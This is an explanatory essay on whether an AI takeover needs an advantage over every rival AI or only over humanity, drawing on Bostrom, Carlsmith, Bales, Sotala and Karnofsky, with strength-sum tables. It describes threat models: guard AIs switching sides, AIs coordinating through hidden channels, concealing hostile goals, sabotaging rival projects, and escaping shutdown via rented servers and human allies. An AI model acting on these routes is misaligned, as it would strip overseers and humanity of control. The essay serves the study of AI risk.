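# Does an AI takeover require beating every rival, or only humanity?

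## What a decisive advantage means, and over whom

An AI takeover is a possible future event, or longer process, in which artificial intelligence systems seize power from people. Researchers worry mainly about misaligned AIs, whose goals conflict with the wishes of the people they should serve. How likely a takeover is depends partly on how much power such an AI would need. The usual term for enough power is a "decisive strategic advantage", which writers use to mean either an advantage over everybody, including other AIs, or an advantage over humanity.

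An AI could have a decisive advantage over humanity without having one over its rivals. Suppose that three companies in three countries each run an AI far more capable than any human organisation, and that the three AIs are about equally strong. Any one of them could overpower the world's governments and armed forces if the other two did nothing. None could defeat the other two, so none could rule the world alone, but people could still lose control of it, either to one AI while the others did nothing or to all three at once. Whether these people are safe from a takeover therefore depends on whether a takeover requires an advantage over every rival or only over humanity.

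### Bostrom's definitions

The older sense comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose *What is a Singleton?* (2005) defined a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and it effectively controls the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. A democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, or even a moral code that enforced itself everywhere could qualify. A superintelligent machine qualifies only if it is so powerful that "no other entity could threaten its existence or thwart its plans", and "entity" plainly includes other machines. Bostrom also excluded a world government on Earth if independent space colonies lay within reach.

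In chapter 5 of *Superintelligence* (2014), on how a singleton might come about, Bostrom defined a decisive strategic advantage as "a level of technological and other advantages" sufficient for "complete world domination". The holder could use this advantage to build a singleton, but might not. Bostrom's rough historical parallel is the United States between 1945 and 1949, when it alone had nuclear weapons. It may have had a decisive military advantage then, or been able to get one, but it did not impose a world government.

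Bostrom's definition does not mention rival AIs, but its wording implies that an AI must be able to defeat them too. Suppose one AI can defeat every government but not a second AI. The second AI can keep its data centres, its weapons and any territory it controls, and it can block the first AI's plans wherever it cares enough to fight. Part of the world is then outside the first AI's control, so its domination is incomplete and it has no decisive strategic advantage by Bostrom's definition.

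The rest of the chapter supports this reading. Katja Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, a summary for an online reading group, restated Bostrom's condition as a big enough gap in capability between one project and the others, so the comparison is with the nearest competitor. *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* (2022) quotes Bostrom describing a front-runner that could "parlay its lead into permanent control by disabling the competing projects". An AI that did not disable its competitors would therefore not fit Bostrom's description.

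Some later definitions are stricter still. Takahashi (2023), in *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence*, took the phrase to mean having effective countermeasures against all possible moves by the opponents. In Takahashi's view, reasoning faster and better than every other agent would not be enough, because the leader would also have to predict disturbances from the environment. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* page adds that domination may require a position that no existing or future attack could overturn. It also notes that the standard depends on the holder's situation, since a technology that could have conquered the world in the year 1000 might not be sufficient today. So the arrival of strong rival AIs makes a decisive advantage harder for each of them to achieve.

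### From world domination to an advantage over humanity

Other writers kept Bostrom's term but changed whom the advantage is over. Sotala (2016), in *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios*, wrote of AIs gaining a decisive advantage "over humanity". In some of Sotala's routes, much as in Bostrom's, an AI leaps ahead before people can react. In another, employers gradually automate tasks because machines are cheaper or better, until AI systems run large parts of society, and those systems may not stay docile. No AI has to outstrip the others on that route, because the advantage depends on the share of society that AIs run between them.

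Carlsmith (2024) gives the clearest statement of the newer sense in *On first critical tries in AI alignment*. He asks whether people really have only one chance to get an AI's goals right, and looks for the first point at which AIs have a decisive strategic advantage over humanity, meaning roughly that they could kill or disempower all humans if they tried. From then on, people can no longer rely on the AIs being too weak to cause such a disaster and depend instead on the AIs not wanting to. Whether the AIs could also defeat one another doesn't matter for this purpose. Carlsmith also distinguishes four types of advantage, according to whether AIs act alone, in concert or merely in the same period, and allows that in the uncoordinated types the AIs might be fighting among themselves.

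The change is not quite complete, even in Carlsmith's essay. When he describes a lone AI, success means both killing all humans and taking over the world. These are much the same thing if the AI has no serious rivals. They differ in the three-company scenario, because an AI could remove people from power and still face two equally powerful rivals.

Carlsmith also settled two points that affect both senses. First, he counts many copies as a single agent if they work towards the same outcomes in the world and share a line of descent, so ten thousand copies of one model with a common aim are one AI, while similar AIs from different companies are several. Without such a rule, it would be unclear whether a group of AIs was a set of rivals or one large contender. Second, he treats "could take over" as a matter of degree. Any attempt succeeds with some probability, so successive systems may have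 better and better odds without there being a particular day on which an AI acquires the advantage.

Bostrom's sense is still in use. *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI*, a 2026 survey by Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, describes a "dominance doctrine", according to which the first actor to build superintelligence gains a decisive strategic advantage "over all other actors". In this doctrine, the actor is typically a state that keeps its AI under control and uses it against other states. The survey treats humanity's loss of control over AI as a separate doctrine, with extinction or permanent disempowerment as its outcome. Carlsmith's essay also uses the phrase "decisive strategic advantage", but for an advantage over a different opponent.

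Grace observed in 2014 that all the running copies of an AI program might together be far more capable than the rest of humanity's joint efforts, yet the program might have no decisive strategic advantage because different parties controlled the copies. That is correct in Bostrom's sense of the term, but it is reassuring for people only as long as those parties keep control of their copies.

### Mass harm, disempowerment and domination

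A third term covers attackers that can do terrible damage without gaining any power. Sotala's 2018 post *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"* proposed the term "major strategic advantage", meaning technological and other advantages large enough to expose human society to a catastrophic risk. A catastrophe in this sense might seriously damage human well-being on a global scale and cause ten million or more deaths. That is roughly one in every eight hundred people now alive, so the threshold is far short of ending human rule.

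It is also much easier to reach. Sotala argued that an AI would not have to surpass people at everything. Skill in biological warfare, cyberwarfare or social manipulation might be enough, with the level needed depending on the world's defences. A person of ordinary intelligence could start a world war if they had authority over a nuclear arsenal. An AI might even attack when its chances were poor, for fear that another AI would move first. Being able to do such damage would not put the attacker in charge. A state with a large nuclear arsenal can kill tens of millions of people today but cannot govern the world.

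In the debate about AI takeover, disempowerment means a lasting loss of humans' ability to shape their collective future. Extinction is the extreme case, but people might also live on in comfort with no say in what happens next.

Bales's *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* distinguishes two kinds of power. *Power-to* is the capacity to undertake a broad range of actions. *Power-over* is the ability to get somebody else to do what they would not otherwise have done. If one party holds illegitimate power over another, the second is disempowered by definition. But one party can gain power-to without leaving anyone worse off. For example, a researcher who cures a cancer may grow rich, and the patients gain too.

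The standard reason to expect AIs to seek power is that money, energy and computing equipment are useful for almost any goal. This is a reason to expect them to seek power-to, but it does not follow that people will lose power. Bales shows that the quick argument from "AIs will be powerful" to "humans will be powerless" switches from one meaning of "power" to the other.

Bales then offers two ways to repair the argument. The first relies on power-over. An AI might want to control people to use their labour, or to stop them from switching it off or building a competitor. This works only within what Bales calls a Goldilocks zone of capability, where the AI is capable enough to control people but not so capable that it has little to gain from their work and little to fear from their resistance. The argument is also most straightforward if force serves the AI better than trade, which is far from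 certain when people can retaliate or ally with other AIs. Bales adds that an AI that kept to peaceful means might still disempower people to some extent, by using economic levers and social manipulation to gain power over them.

The second repair does not require the AI to control anyone. In gathering resources for its own purposes, an AI might take the land, energy or materials that people live on, or make the world less hospitable to them. How far it would go depends on its goals. An AI with a modest task needs few resources, but one whose goals cover long periods and large scales, and for which more is always better, might take nearly everything it could. Bales thinks it is an open question whether AIs will have such goals, and considers the existing case for radical disempowerment speculative.

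Bales distinguishes three outcomes for people. Incapacitation is the loss of the capacity to build a good daily life. Disenfranchisement is humanity's loss of influence over the course of civilisation, and is the closest of the three to disempowerment as defined above. Domination is illegitimate power over people. It has little to do with Bostrom's world domination, since a local tyrant can dominate people in Bales's sense without coming close to dominating the world.

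It is not always clear what counts as disempowering humanity. Bales imagines a future in which humans keep most of the Earth's resources and run a flourishing society there, while AIs take the rest of the Milky Way, perhaps because people hold weapons that make attacking the Earth too risky. Humanity would then have no say in most of what civilisation became. Bales calls this disenfranchisement and leaves it somewhat open whether it also counts as disempowerment.

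In this analysis, how much people lose to an AI does not depend on whether it has also beaten other AIs. One of the three AIs in the opening case could take farmland and power stations from people while in a stalemate with the other two, and the people would have lost as much as if it had ruled the world.

### How the two bars are related

There are two bars for a takeover. To clear the higher one, an AI must be able to defeat human institutions and every other AI combined. To clear the lower one, an AI or a group of AIs must be able to take power from human institutions and whatever defends them. "Human institutions" here means governments, armed forces, companies and the other bodies through which people hold power, along with the tools they reliably control.

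An AI that could defeat all its opponents at once could also defeat the defenders of human institutions, because those defenders, even if they include some rival AIs, are among the same opponents. This claim is only about ability. An AI with complete superiority might choose to leave people in charge of their own affairs, and Bostrom's democratic world republic would be a singleton in which people ruled.

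An AI that can overpower humanity can't necessarily beat every rival AI. In the example of the three companies, each company's AI can overpower human governments if its rivals don't intervene, but none can beat those rivals. The difference between the two requirements depends on what the rivals would do. If every other AI would fight for people, the attacker has to defeat them all, and the two requirements are the same.

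The ability to cause mass harm is a third threshold, but it may not always be the lowest. An AI that could disempower humanity by force could presumably also kill ten million people. But on Sotala's gradual route, systems with no special ability to wage war might leave people without power and kill nobody.

The distinction between beating every rival and beating only humanity also complicates a familiar way of sorting possible futures into unipolar worlds, where a single agent dominates, and multipolar worlds, where several powerful agents persist. In *The polarity problem*, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively judge multipolar worlds safer because humans are less likely to be disempowered in them. That may be right, but it does not follow from the definition. Bales, for example, describes a multipolar world as one where no single AI has a decisive strategic advantage and several can compete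 for power. This rules out an AI that can beat every rival, but one or more AIs might still be able to beat humanity, and people might hold no power at all.

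## How the gap depends on what the other AIs do

An AI that tries to take power from people has to defeat the rivals that would fight for them, but it can leave the others alone. Suppose each party's strength, including its weapons, money, computing power and skill, is a single number, and the side with the larger total wins. The two bars, beating every rival and beating only humanity, can then be written as inequalities.

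Higher bar: strength of one AI > strength of humans + strength of all other AIs

Lower bar: strength of the attackers > strength of humans + strength of the AIs that defend them

These inequalities are simplified illustrations and do not come from the literature. Human strength includes the tools people reliably control, including any AI that follows its operators' instructions. The defenders in the second inequality are AIs that side with humans for their own reasons. The tools could matter a lot. Bales expects people to retaliate against a hostile AI with whatever systems they control, and thinks that even less sophisticated systems might help close the gap in capability.

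If an AI attacks alone, the gap between the strength it needs to beat every rival and the strength it needs to beat only humanity and its defenders equals the strength of the rivals that would not defend humans. If all of them would, there is no gap. A rival that joins the attack adds its strength to the attackers' side as well as being absent from the defence.

### A worked example

Suppose humans have a strength of 100 and five separate AIs have 60 each. To beat every rival, an AI would have to overcome a combined strength of 340 (100 for humans and 240 for the other four AIs), far more than its own. Nor could it beat humans if the other AIs stood aside. A group of AIs could beat humans, depending on how the five split into sides.

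| AIs attacking | AIs defending humans | AIs standing aside | Attack against defence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 4 | 60 to 100 | Attack fails |
| 2 | 0 | 3 | 120 to 100 | Attack succeeds |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 120 to 160 | Attack fails |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 180 to 160 | Attack succeeds |
| 3 | 2 | 0 | 180 to 220 | Attack fails |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 240 to 160 | Attack succeeds |

With these numbers, attackers win only if they outnumber defenders by at least two, so one AI's decision can settle the result. Two attackers win if the other three AIs stand aside, but fail if even one defends. Three attackers fail only if both remaining AIs defend. Four attackers win even if the one remaining AI defends.

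If each AI's strength rises to 120 while humans stay at 100, any one AI could disempower undefended humans. But the higher bar rises to 580, because each AI's rivals have grown too. Equal growth can never enable any of the five AIs to clear the higher bar, since the other four together are always four times as strong. General progress in AI could therefore make people much easier to overpower without putting any AI in a position to rule the rest.

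Defenders also protect less at the new strengths. One defender still stops a lone attacker, by 220 to 120, but two attackers now beat one defender, by 240 to 220. The attackers need only outnumber the defenders, so any three of the five AIs could take power whatever the other two did.

### What adding up strengths leaves out

The sums leave out timing. Researchers who model conflict often use a "contest success function", a formula that turns inputs such as troop numbers into a result, and adding up strengths is about the crudest one. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein observe that a typical military decision weighs the two sides' strengths at a single moment, whereas an AI ahead of its competitors can start using its resources sooner. They therefore measure everything in time and ask whether the attack is ready before the defence. On that view, a defender with a strength of 60 that needs another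 month to prepare adds nothing to today's total.

A single number also doesn't show what each AI is good at. An AI that excels at finding software flaws may be no help against an engineered disease, however high its overall score. A lead of 120 to 100 also would not guarantee victory in a real conflict.

The sides can also change once a conflict starts. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026), which models an AI's incentive to confront humans, considers whether people might play AIs off against each other and finds such interactions difficult to formalise. It warns that a single AI with something to gain from a takeover could start an arms race or a confrontation that draws in others. In the first version of the example, one attacker loses to humans by 60 to 100, but if its attack prompts a second AI to join, humans lose. Knowing which AIs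 are hostile today is therefore not enough to predict the result, because some of the others may be waiting for another AI to attack first.

The arithmetic also leaves out what happens after the attack. In the case where humans and two defenders beat three attackers by 220 to 180, the defenders have a combined strength of 120, against 100 for the humans. If the attackers are out of action and the defenders have not suffered much in the fighting, the defenders could take power themselves. Humans would then depend on the goodwill of the AIs that stopped the first takeover attempt. Comparing fighting strength also leaves out gradual disempowerment, which involves no attack.

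### Carlsmith's four types of advantage

Dependence on AI defenders is central to *On first critical tries in AI alignment*, where Carlsmith defines his four types of advantage over humanity roughly as follows:

- An AI has a unilateral advantage if it could take over by trying, even without the cooperation of other AIs.
- A set of AIs has a coordination advantage if it would succeed by coordinating, and its members are able to coordinate.
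- A short-term correlation advantage exists if nearly all humans would lose power should some set of AIs seek power in harmful ways within a relatively short period, even without coordinating.
- A long-term correlation advantage is the same, except that the AIs' actions fall within a relatively long period.

The first definition does not specify whether an AI that merely stands aside is cooperating. In the example, when each AI has a strength of 120, all five have a unilateral advantage if standing aside does not count as cooperation and the others would stand aside. None has one if at least one rival would defend humans. Several AIs could therefore hold a unilateral advantage over humanity at the same time, but at most one can meet the higher bar of being stronger than everyone else combined.

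A coordination advantage requires both strength and the ability to act together. Two AIs with a strength of 60 each could defeat undefended humans, but they would have no coordination advantage if they had no way to agree. Carlsmith treats a unilateral advantage as the special case in which the set of AIs has one member. Whether AIs that could coordinate against people would choose to do so is a separate question.

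The two types of correlation differ in how much time people have to recover. Suppose two AIs, each with a strength of 60, attack six months apart without contact between them. Humans, with a strength of 100, beat the first, rebuild to full strength, and beat the second. But a shock such as a war could set off several AIs at once. If both attack in the same week, humans face a combined strength of 120, minus whatever the AIs use up fighting each other. Carlsmith concedes that the term "decisive strategic advantage" is a stretch here, because AIs that do not coordinate need not be following any coherent strategy.

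In Carlsmith's view, the unilateral type is the easiest to avoid. People would have to keep the rest of the world strong enough that no single AI could take over, and he thinks they should aim for this. A coordination advantage is harder to avoid, and a short-term correlation advantage is harder still, because cutting off communication between AIs can prevent coordination but not correlation. A long-term correlation advantage is easier to avoid than a short-term one, because people have longer to notice and correct each AI's behaviour. But it would be more worrying if they failed to avoid it, because AIs that turned against people at quite different times could still disempower them.

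#### The guards problem

Carlsmith expects coordination advantages mainly because of how people would guard against unilateral ones. Suppose developers build an AI, Agent A, so powerful that only other powerful AIs can keep it from taking over. People might need one AI (Agent B) to defend their networks against a superhuman hacker, another (Agent C) to supervise an assistant whose behaviour they cannot follow, and a third (Agent D) to run an army that can resist a rival AI-run army. These guards stop A from having an advantage over humanity by itself. But A, B, C and D together may now be able to take over, because much of people's protection from A came from the guards' own strength.

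If A has a strength of 120 and humans have 100, humans need help to resist it. With one guard AI of strength 120 on their side, they outmatch A by 220 to 120. If the guard changes sides, the two AIs outmatch humans by 240 to 100. When strengths simply add up like this, any AI that humans cannot resist without a guard can also beat them with the guard on its side.

Carlsmith points out that it still does not strictly follow that the AIs have a coordination advantage. His definition requires that they be able to coordinate, and B, C and D restraining A does not show that they can. They might need private channels, or messages that people could not interpret, and people might deny them both. An AI that monitors another's code may have no way to propose a conspiracy to it. Carlsmith considers blocking such communication a useful line of defence against AIs that are only somewhat superhuman, but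 he expects it to be difficult against highly superintelligent ones working in settings that people do not understand.

The first step of the argument may also be wrong, because people might not need AI agents as guards. AI systems that do not pursue goals of their own could do some of the work, as could ordinary technology whose workings people can verify. Humans could do part of it themselves, perhaps with enhanced abilities, and some kinds of defence might take far fewer resources than the attacks they stop. In the example, all of these would raise human strength above 100 without adding an AI that could change sides. Carlsmith still thinks that people will probably come to need AI guards if development continues unabated, and that some set of AIs will probably end up with a coordination advantage.

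Human societies already face a similar situation. No person today could take over the world without other people's cooperation, but Carlsmith suggests that some groups might be able to seize power, at least within a single country, if all their members acted together. A country's armed forces are an obvious candidate. People feel fairly safe from such groups partly because most members do not want to seize power, and partly for other reasons, such as the difficulty of organising a plot among people with families, rivalries and doubts. It is unclear how far these other reasons would apply to AIs, since copies of one model might trust one another much more easily than soldiers do.

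### What "unipolar" and "multipolar" leave unsaid

Carlsmith's types concern how AIs might take power from people, while "unipolar" and "multipolar" describe only how many powerful agents there are. Humans could keep or lose power in either a unipolar or a multipolar world, so there are four possible combinations.

| | Humans keep power | Humans lose power |
|---|---|---|
| One dominant AI | The AI guarantees security and leaves other decisions to people or their representatives | The AI defeats or outlasts its rivals and rules without regard to people |
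| Several powerful AIs | AIs restrain one another, or enough of them defend human institutions | AIs take power jointly, separately or by degrees, and none rules the others |

Bostrom described a version of the top left cell. A superintelligent machine with supreme power might only enforce a few background conditions, such as security, and do it so subtly that people would hardly notice it in daily life. People could set its goals themselves or elect representatives to do so. But they might not be able to rely on it to keep to that role, since by assumption nobody could overrule it.

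In the bottom left cell, people keep power although several AIs are stronger than they are. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suggest that humans could have influence as coalition members, much as small states do in international politics. The comparison works best when the opposing sides are closely matched. If each AI in the example had a strength of 1,000, the humans' strength of 100 would decide a contest of two AIs against two, but not one of three against two. A small partner may also lose its influence when its larger allies no longer need it.

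People's positions in a multipolar world might be very uneven. *Superintelligence 17*, a reading-group summary of part of Bostrom's chapter on multipolar scenarios, describes a world with cheap machine substitutes for human workers, little regulation and strong property rights. Wages would fall to about the price of the substitutes, perhaps below what a person needs to live on, while capital earned all the income. People who owned capital would become very rich, and everyone else would depend on charity or redistribution. Such a world could belong in either of the bottom cells. The owners might keep a lot of influence, but only as long as the AIs respected their property.

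Some definitions of takeover concern only whether humans lose power, however many AIs there are. *How plausible are AI takeover scenarios?*, a post introducing two articles, uses the term for a future in which AI systems make the most consequential decisions and have goals that are undesirable by human standards. This definition covers both cells in the right-hand column. Evidence that one AI is unlikely to dominate the others makes the top right cell less likely, but it doesn't show how the remaining probability is split between the two bottom cells.

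### Is a coalition already a singleton?

The rows of the table are less distinct than they look, because a group of AIs with binding rules might count as one ruler. Bales mentions in a footnote that if a coalition of AIs could easily seize control of civilisation, its members might sign a binding contract to do so and to use that control to promote all their goals. This could be worthwhile even for AIs with modest aims, though Bales notes that it assumes a great deal about their power and ability to coordinate.

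On Bostrom's broad definition, such a coalition could well be a singleton. A singleton can contain many independent agents with different goals, as a liberal democracy does. Even values that all advanced cultures happened to share could make those cultures an "agency" in his sense. All singletons can solve global coordination problems, such as arms races. A self-enforcing moral code, one of his examples, might gain this ability if its followers had to favour one another, because outsiders would then benefit from adopting it and it would eventually spread to everyone.

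A coalition would still have to meet Bostrom's other conditions, which include being able to prevent threats from inside and outside. In the first version of the example, two AIs can defeat humans while the other three stand aside. But the two then have a combined strength of 120 against the outsiders' 180, so they are not a singleton, however binding their agreement. Four AIs have a combined strength of 240 against 160 for humans and the fifth AI, so as a group they can beat every rival as well as humanity. If one of the four then broke the rules, the other three could enforce them by 180 to 60, provided they noticed and were willing to act. Without rules that outlasted the victory, the four would be separate powers again, and none could prevent threats from the others.

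*Pause at least after unipolarity* uses "unipolarity" in a similarly broad way. It predicts that a misaligned AI, a victorious country or a peacefully formed coalition will establish something like a worldwide monopoly on violence, and it counts all three as unipolar. The hope is that the rulers would respect countries' sovereignty except in military matters and the building of more powerful AIs. Carlsmith's essay, by contrast, counts AIs from different companies as separate agents even if they have similar goals. The two ways of counting are compatible because a world can have several powerful agents under a single system of rules.

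Whether a coalition of AIs counts as a singleton affects claims about safety. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein describe the unipolar outcome as one in which a single superintelligence defeats all the others. A joint takeover by several AIs would therefore be multipolar in their sense and would count against their view that multipolar worlds are safer. Classing every binding coalition as a singleton would make that takeover unipolar instead, so multipolar worlds would look safer even though the risk was the same.

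People would not necessarily lose power if AIs formed a coalition. Bales notes that AIs might build institutions that limit their own members' power over humans, perhaps because some members cared about human flourishing. If all five AIs in the example instead joined a coalition against people, the group would have no rivals outside it and would need only to exceed humans' 100, so the two bars would be the same for the group. With binding rules, the five could together achieve world domination as Bostrom defines it, even though none of them had defeated another.

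## How hard it would be to overpower human institutions

If no rival AI defended people, an attacker would face only human institutions and their tools. The worked example gave these a strength of 100, but a real attacker would have to overcome specific obstacles, such as weapons, officials who follow lawful orders, and people's ability to switch computers off. Writers on AI risk describe three main ways past them. An AI might be far better than people in a few important fields. AIs might be no more able than people but extremely numerous. Or people might themselves put AIs in charge of the economy and the armed forces.

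### Superiority in a few fields

Skills such as social manipulation, cyberwarfare and biological warfare might make an AI dangerous even if it did not surpass people at everything. In *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk*, Sotala calls these skills "crucial capabilities" and writes that they could emerge anywhere on the path from narrow AI, which handles one kind of task, to full superintelligence.

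People can strengthen their defenses in each field. Quicker detection of outbreaks, fewer software flaws and rules that stop one deceived official from giving a dangerous order would all make human institutions harder to overpower.

The weakest step in this route is the one from damage to control. Sotala picked the three fields because an AI could use them to inflict major damage, and one of Sotala's scenarios ends with damage alone. Many misaligned AIs of modest ability try to break free, and some do catastrophic harm before people contain them. None takes over, although Sotala adds that such disasters could leave institutions less able to handle the next AI. In another scenario, an AI gains control by working through an institution instead of attacking one. Google follows an AI adviser's recommendations until the company is too powerful for society to restrain, while code the adviser wrote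 quietly sabotages other AI projects.

An AI that relied on force would have to survive retaliation. Pimpale, in *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, collects critics' reasons for doubting that intelligence turns quickly into military power. Building a new weapon may take a lot of energy, time and physical experiments. Armed forces may struggle to integrate it, and it may fail outside tests. The victim may also retaliate. Nuclear deterrence rests on the expectation that a state can absorb a first strike and still do unacceptable damage to the attacker, so an attacker has to destroy the victim's ability or will to respond, or withstand the retaliation. A misaligned AI might not care about threats to cities, but it would care about threats to data centres, and Pimpale considers AI development quite vulnerable to physical attack and cyberattack at present.

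A superintelligence might be able to remove the threat of retaliation. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) report that some analysts expect AI to locate an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or to build a missile defence without leaks. The political scientist James Fearon thinks that countermeasures could thwart such efforts, and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome them. Rendall and colleagues suggest that people speculating about this may be like gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. The comparison is a good reason not to be certain that deterrence would hold, but it is not evidence that deterrence would fail.

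Pimpale is more optimistic that defenders would have some idea of what to prepare for. The first dangerous technologies an advanced AI develops will probably be ones people already consider feasible, because those are the easiest to reach, and an attacker worried about competitors would want to use the first one that worked.

### Strength in numbers

Karnofsky (2022), in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, argues that AIs would not need exceptional skill. He imagines a system that can do anything a person working remotely from a computer can do. Training such a system takes far more computing than running it, so the computers that trained it could then run a great many copies. His figures, which he adapts from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, are 10³⁰ operations to train the system and 10¹⁴ operations per second to run one copy:

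10³⁰ operations ÷ 10¹⁴ operations per second = 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years

If training took a year, the same computers could run about 300 million copies of the AI at once for the next year. Karnofsky estimates that this is 5–10% of the size of the world's working-age population, and over 100 times the number of active and reserve personnel in the US armed forces. The copies could then earn money to rent more computers, and find ways to run on less computing power, until there were billions of them.

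The number of copies depends heavily on how much computing power each one needs. If each needed ten times as much, there would be about 30 million copies, still more than ten times the size of the US armed forces. Karnofsky's figure for computing power per copy is about a tenth of the report's central estimate, although he notes that the report's central assumptions taken together would give a larger population than his.

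However many copies of the AIs there are, they start out on computers that people can unplug. Karnofsky accepts that this makes a takeover harder. If the AIs' intentions became obvious, people could attack or shut down the few areas that held most of the servers. The AIs would therefore need what he calls a headquarters, property where they could operate without fear of shutdown. They might persuade, pay or threaten people into renting servers for them, or use a company's own servers while appearing to work for it. If they already operated military equipment, they might defend some territory or make a deal with a government. From there they could build weapons and robots until states hesitated to attack them, as states now hesitate to attack many small countries.

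Rendall and colleagues call it a fallacy that people could simply switch off a superintelligence. It could spread copies of itself through the internet, persuade people to leave it on, or break into critical systems to gain bargaining power. They think the only chance to stop a hostile AI would come before it reached superintelligence. Their argument assumes abilities far beyond those of Karnofsky's AIs, which are only about as capable as skilled people.

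AIs that escaped would also lose much of their advantage in numbers. By Karnofsky's figures, running 300 million copies would take all the computing power used to train the system, so a hideout with one per cent of that power could run only 3 million. He believes a modest amount of safe property could house a huge population of AIs, but this would require either much more efficient software or a lot of hardware that nobody noticed. Either is possible but would take time, and people might discover the plan in the meantime.

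Karnofsky thinks limiting the number of AIs would not remove the danger. Even if people ran only a few human-level systems, there would still be many computers that could run more. An AI that broke into enough servers could copy itself, recruit some human allies and have them rent more machines. To an outsider, this might look like an investment firm at work. Companies that rent out computing power could check what large customers do with it, but the AI's allies would have a strong reason to lie.

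Karnofsky's argument also assumes that the AIs work together against people. He dismisses the idea that a balance of power among companies and governments would help, because he thinks the outcome depends on the total number and resources of AIs compared with those of humans. That holds only if the AIs are all on one side. The assumption is easier to accept for copies of a single model with a common aim, which Carlsmith would count as one agent, than for models made by competing companies.

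### Power that people hand over

AIs that already run servers, factories or weapons don't need to seize them, as on the gradual route Sotala describes. Each time machines take over a set of routine tasks, the remaining work demands more flexibility, which increases the incentive to build more general AI and give it control. Developers might also release an AI because they trust it, think confining it is wrong, or are desperate. An AI could even remain an adviser on paper while making the real decisions, if its advice had never been wrong and no employee would risk their job by ignoring it.

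Armed forces have their own reasons to delegate decisions to AI. Rendall and colleagues expect an AI race to speed up the automation of warfare and leave less time for decisions in a crisis, which could tempt governments to let AI decide on nuclear launches. Several states have given assurances that seem to rule this out. But the Soviet Union's "dead hand" system is a precedent for automating launch decisions, and a weaker state that is losing ground might be tempted to do the same.

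An AI on this route has to do its work well and, if its goals conflict with people's, conceal the conflict until it has enough control. People can respond by keeping staff who know how to do the work, restricting what an AI may do without approval, and denying it access to weapons. The route fails as long as people can take back the work they have delegated. If an AI handles all of a company's purchasing but the company can replace it next month, the AI has little power over the company. Taking work back becomes harder once nobody remembers how to do it, or if competitors would profit from the interruption.

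Slow adoption makes human institutions harder to overpower. Rendall and colleagues note that, according to sceptics of rapid change, even brilliant ideas have to go through procurement and production before anyone can use them. The same delays would give institutions time to notice an AI's mistakes before they depended on it, though they might still hand over control eventually.

### Killing people, governing them and replacing them

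An AI's ability to kill people is a poor measure of its ability to take power. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, led a team that asked whether AI could cause human extinction. He writes in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that it would be very hard but not impossible. Even if an AI launched all of the world's 12,000 or more nuclear warheads, some people would probably survive. A disease that killed 99.99% of humanity would leave more than 800,000 people, and a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. The team concluded that an AI would have to aim at extinction, control the physical systems that create the threat, persuade people to help while hiding its actions, and be able to carry on without humans.

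The Existential Risk Observatory, a campaign group, replied in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* that conquerors seldom kill everyone. It cites the Netherlands, which surrendered in 1940 after the bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people, roughly one in 8,000 of the Dutch population. An AI could likewise take control first and cause extinction later, if that were its goal, because people would no longer be able to prevent it.

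The reply is right that a conqueror may need to kill very few people. But the Dutch surrendered to a state whose army was already in the country and could enforce its orders. An AI with only a terrible weapon would have no such army. It could destroy a society by breaking a few of the things people depend on, but to govern one it would need most of those things to keep working. It would also have to keep finding out who was disobeying and be able to respond. An AI might get people to do this work, much as occupiers have ruled through local officials. The Observatory suggests that an AI could manipulate public opinion so that few people resisted, or hire helpers with stolen money.

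Replacing people is harder again, because the AI would have to do every job that its own survival depends on.

### Power stations, chips and repair

If everybody died today, AI systems would not last long, as the research group AI Impacts explains in a post on the risks to an AI of killing all humans. People run the power stations and make the spare parts. The advanced chips that AI uses last about five to seven years, and each step in making them depends on a few key firms in different parts of the world. Much of the necessary knowledge is in engineers' heads, and they pass it on through experience.

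An AI might be able to learn all this, but if it killed people first, its future would depend on skills it had never tested. People would also be likely to notice the tests. They may find it very difficult to tell whether an AI is deceiving them about its goals, but much easier to see that it is making chips or maintaining its own electricity grid. This argument applies to AIs with long-term goals. An AI that did not care about its own future might kill people anyway, just as some murderers also kill themselves.

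A reader of the AI Impacts post thought it exaggerated the AI's difficulties. The reader argued that the finance chief of a medium-sized technology company could do things now that would make it easier for an AI to run without people later, and that companies may soon give AIs that much influence. The reader agreed that an AI would need people for some time, and thought the interesting question was how long.

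Estimates differ enormously. Cotra, who works at the AI testing organisation METR, has proposed "self-sufficient AI" as a milestone. By this she means AIs with enough chips, power stations, factories and robots to go on making copies of themselves indefinitely if every human dropped dead. In January 2026 she thought this might exist within five years, and more likely than not within ten. The journalist Timothy B. Lee gave it less than a 10% chance within twenty years and a median of fifty, in a debate between Cotra and Lee, in *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*

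Cotra and Lee disagree mainly about robots. Cotra suspects that humanoid robots are not yet very useful because their software isn't good enough, in which case better AI would make existing bodies much more valuable. Lee thinks the bodies aren't good enough either, especially the hands. He sees energy efficiency, reliability and the cost of repair as a second major obstacle, because a robot that goes back to the factory every week with a worn-out elbow motor can't economically replace a worker. He also believes that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished, leaving their machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production. Cotra answers that companies have strong commercial reasons to train AIs in these skills, and that more capable AIs could work out the rest by trial and error.

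The number of people an AI needs may matter more than when it stops needing any. Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people now sustain the world's AI systems. If that number fell to thousands or hundreds, an AI might be able to coerce or recruit them all. Lee doubts it would fall that far, because the jobs robots cannot finish are scattered around the world. For example, someone would have to be at a mine in Chile when the machinery there needed a person.

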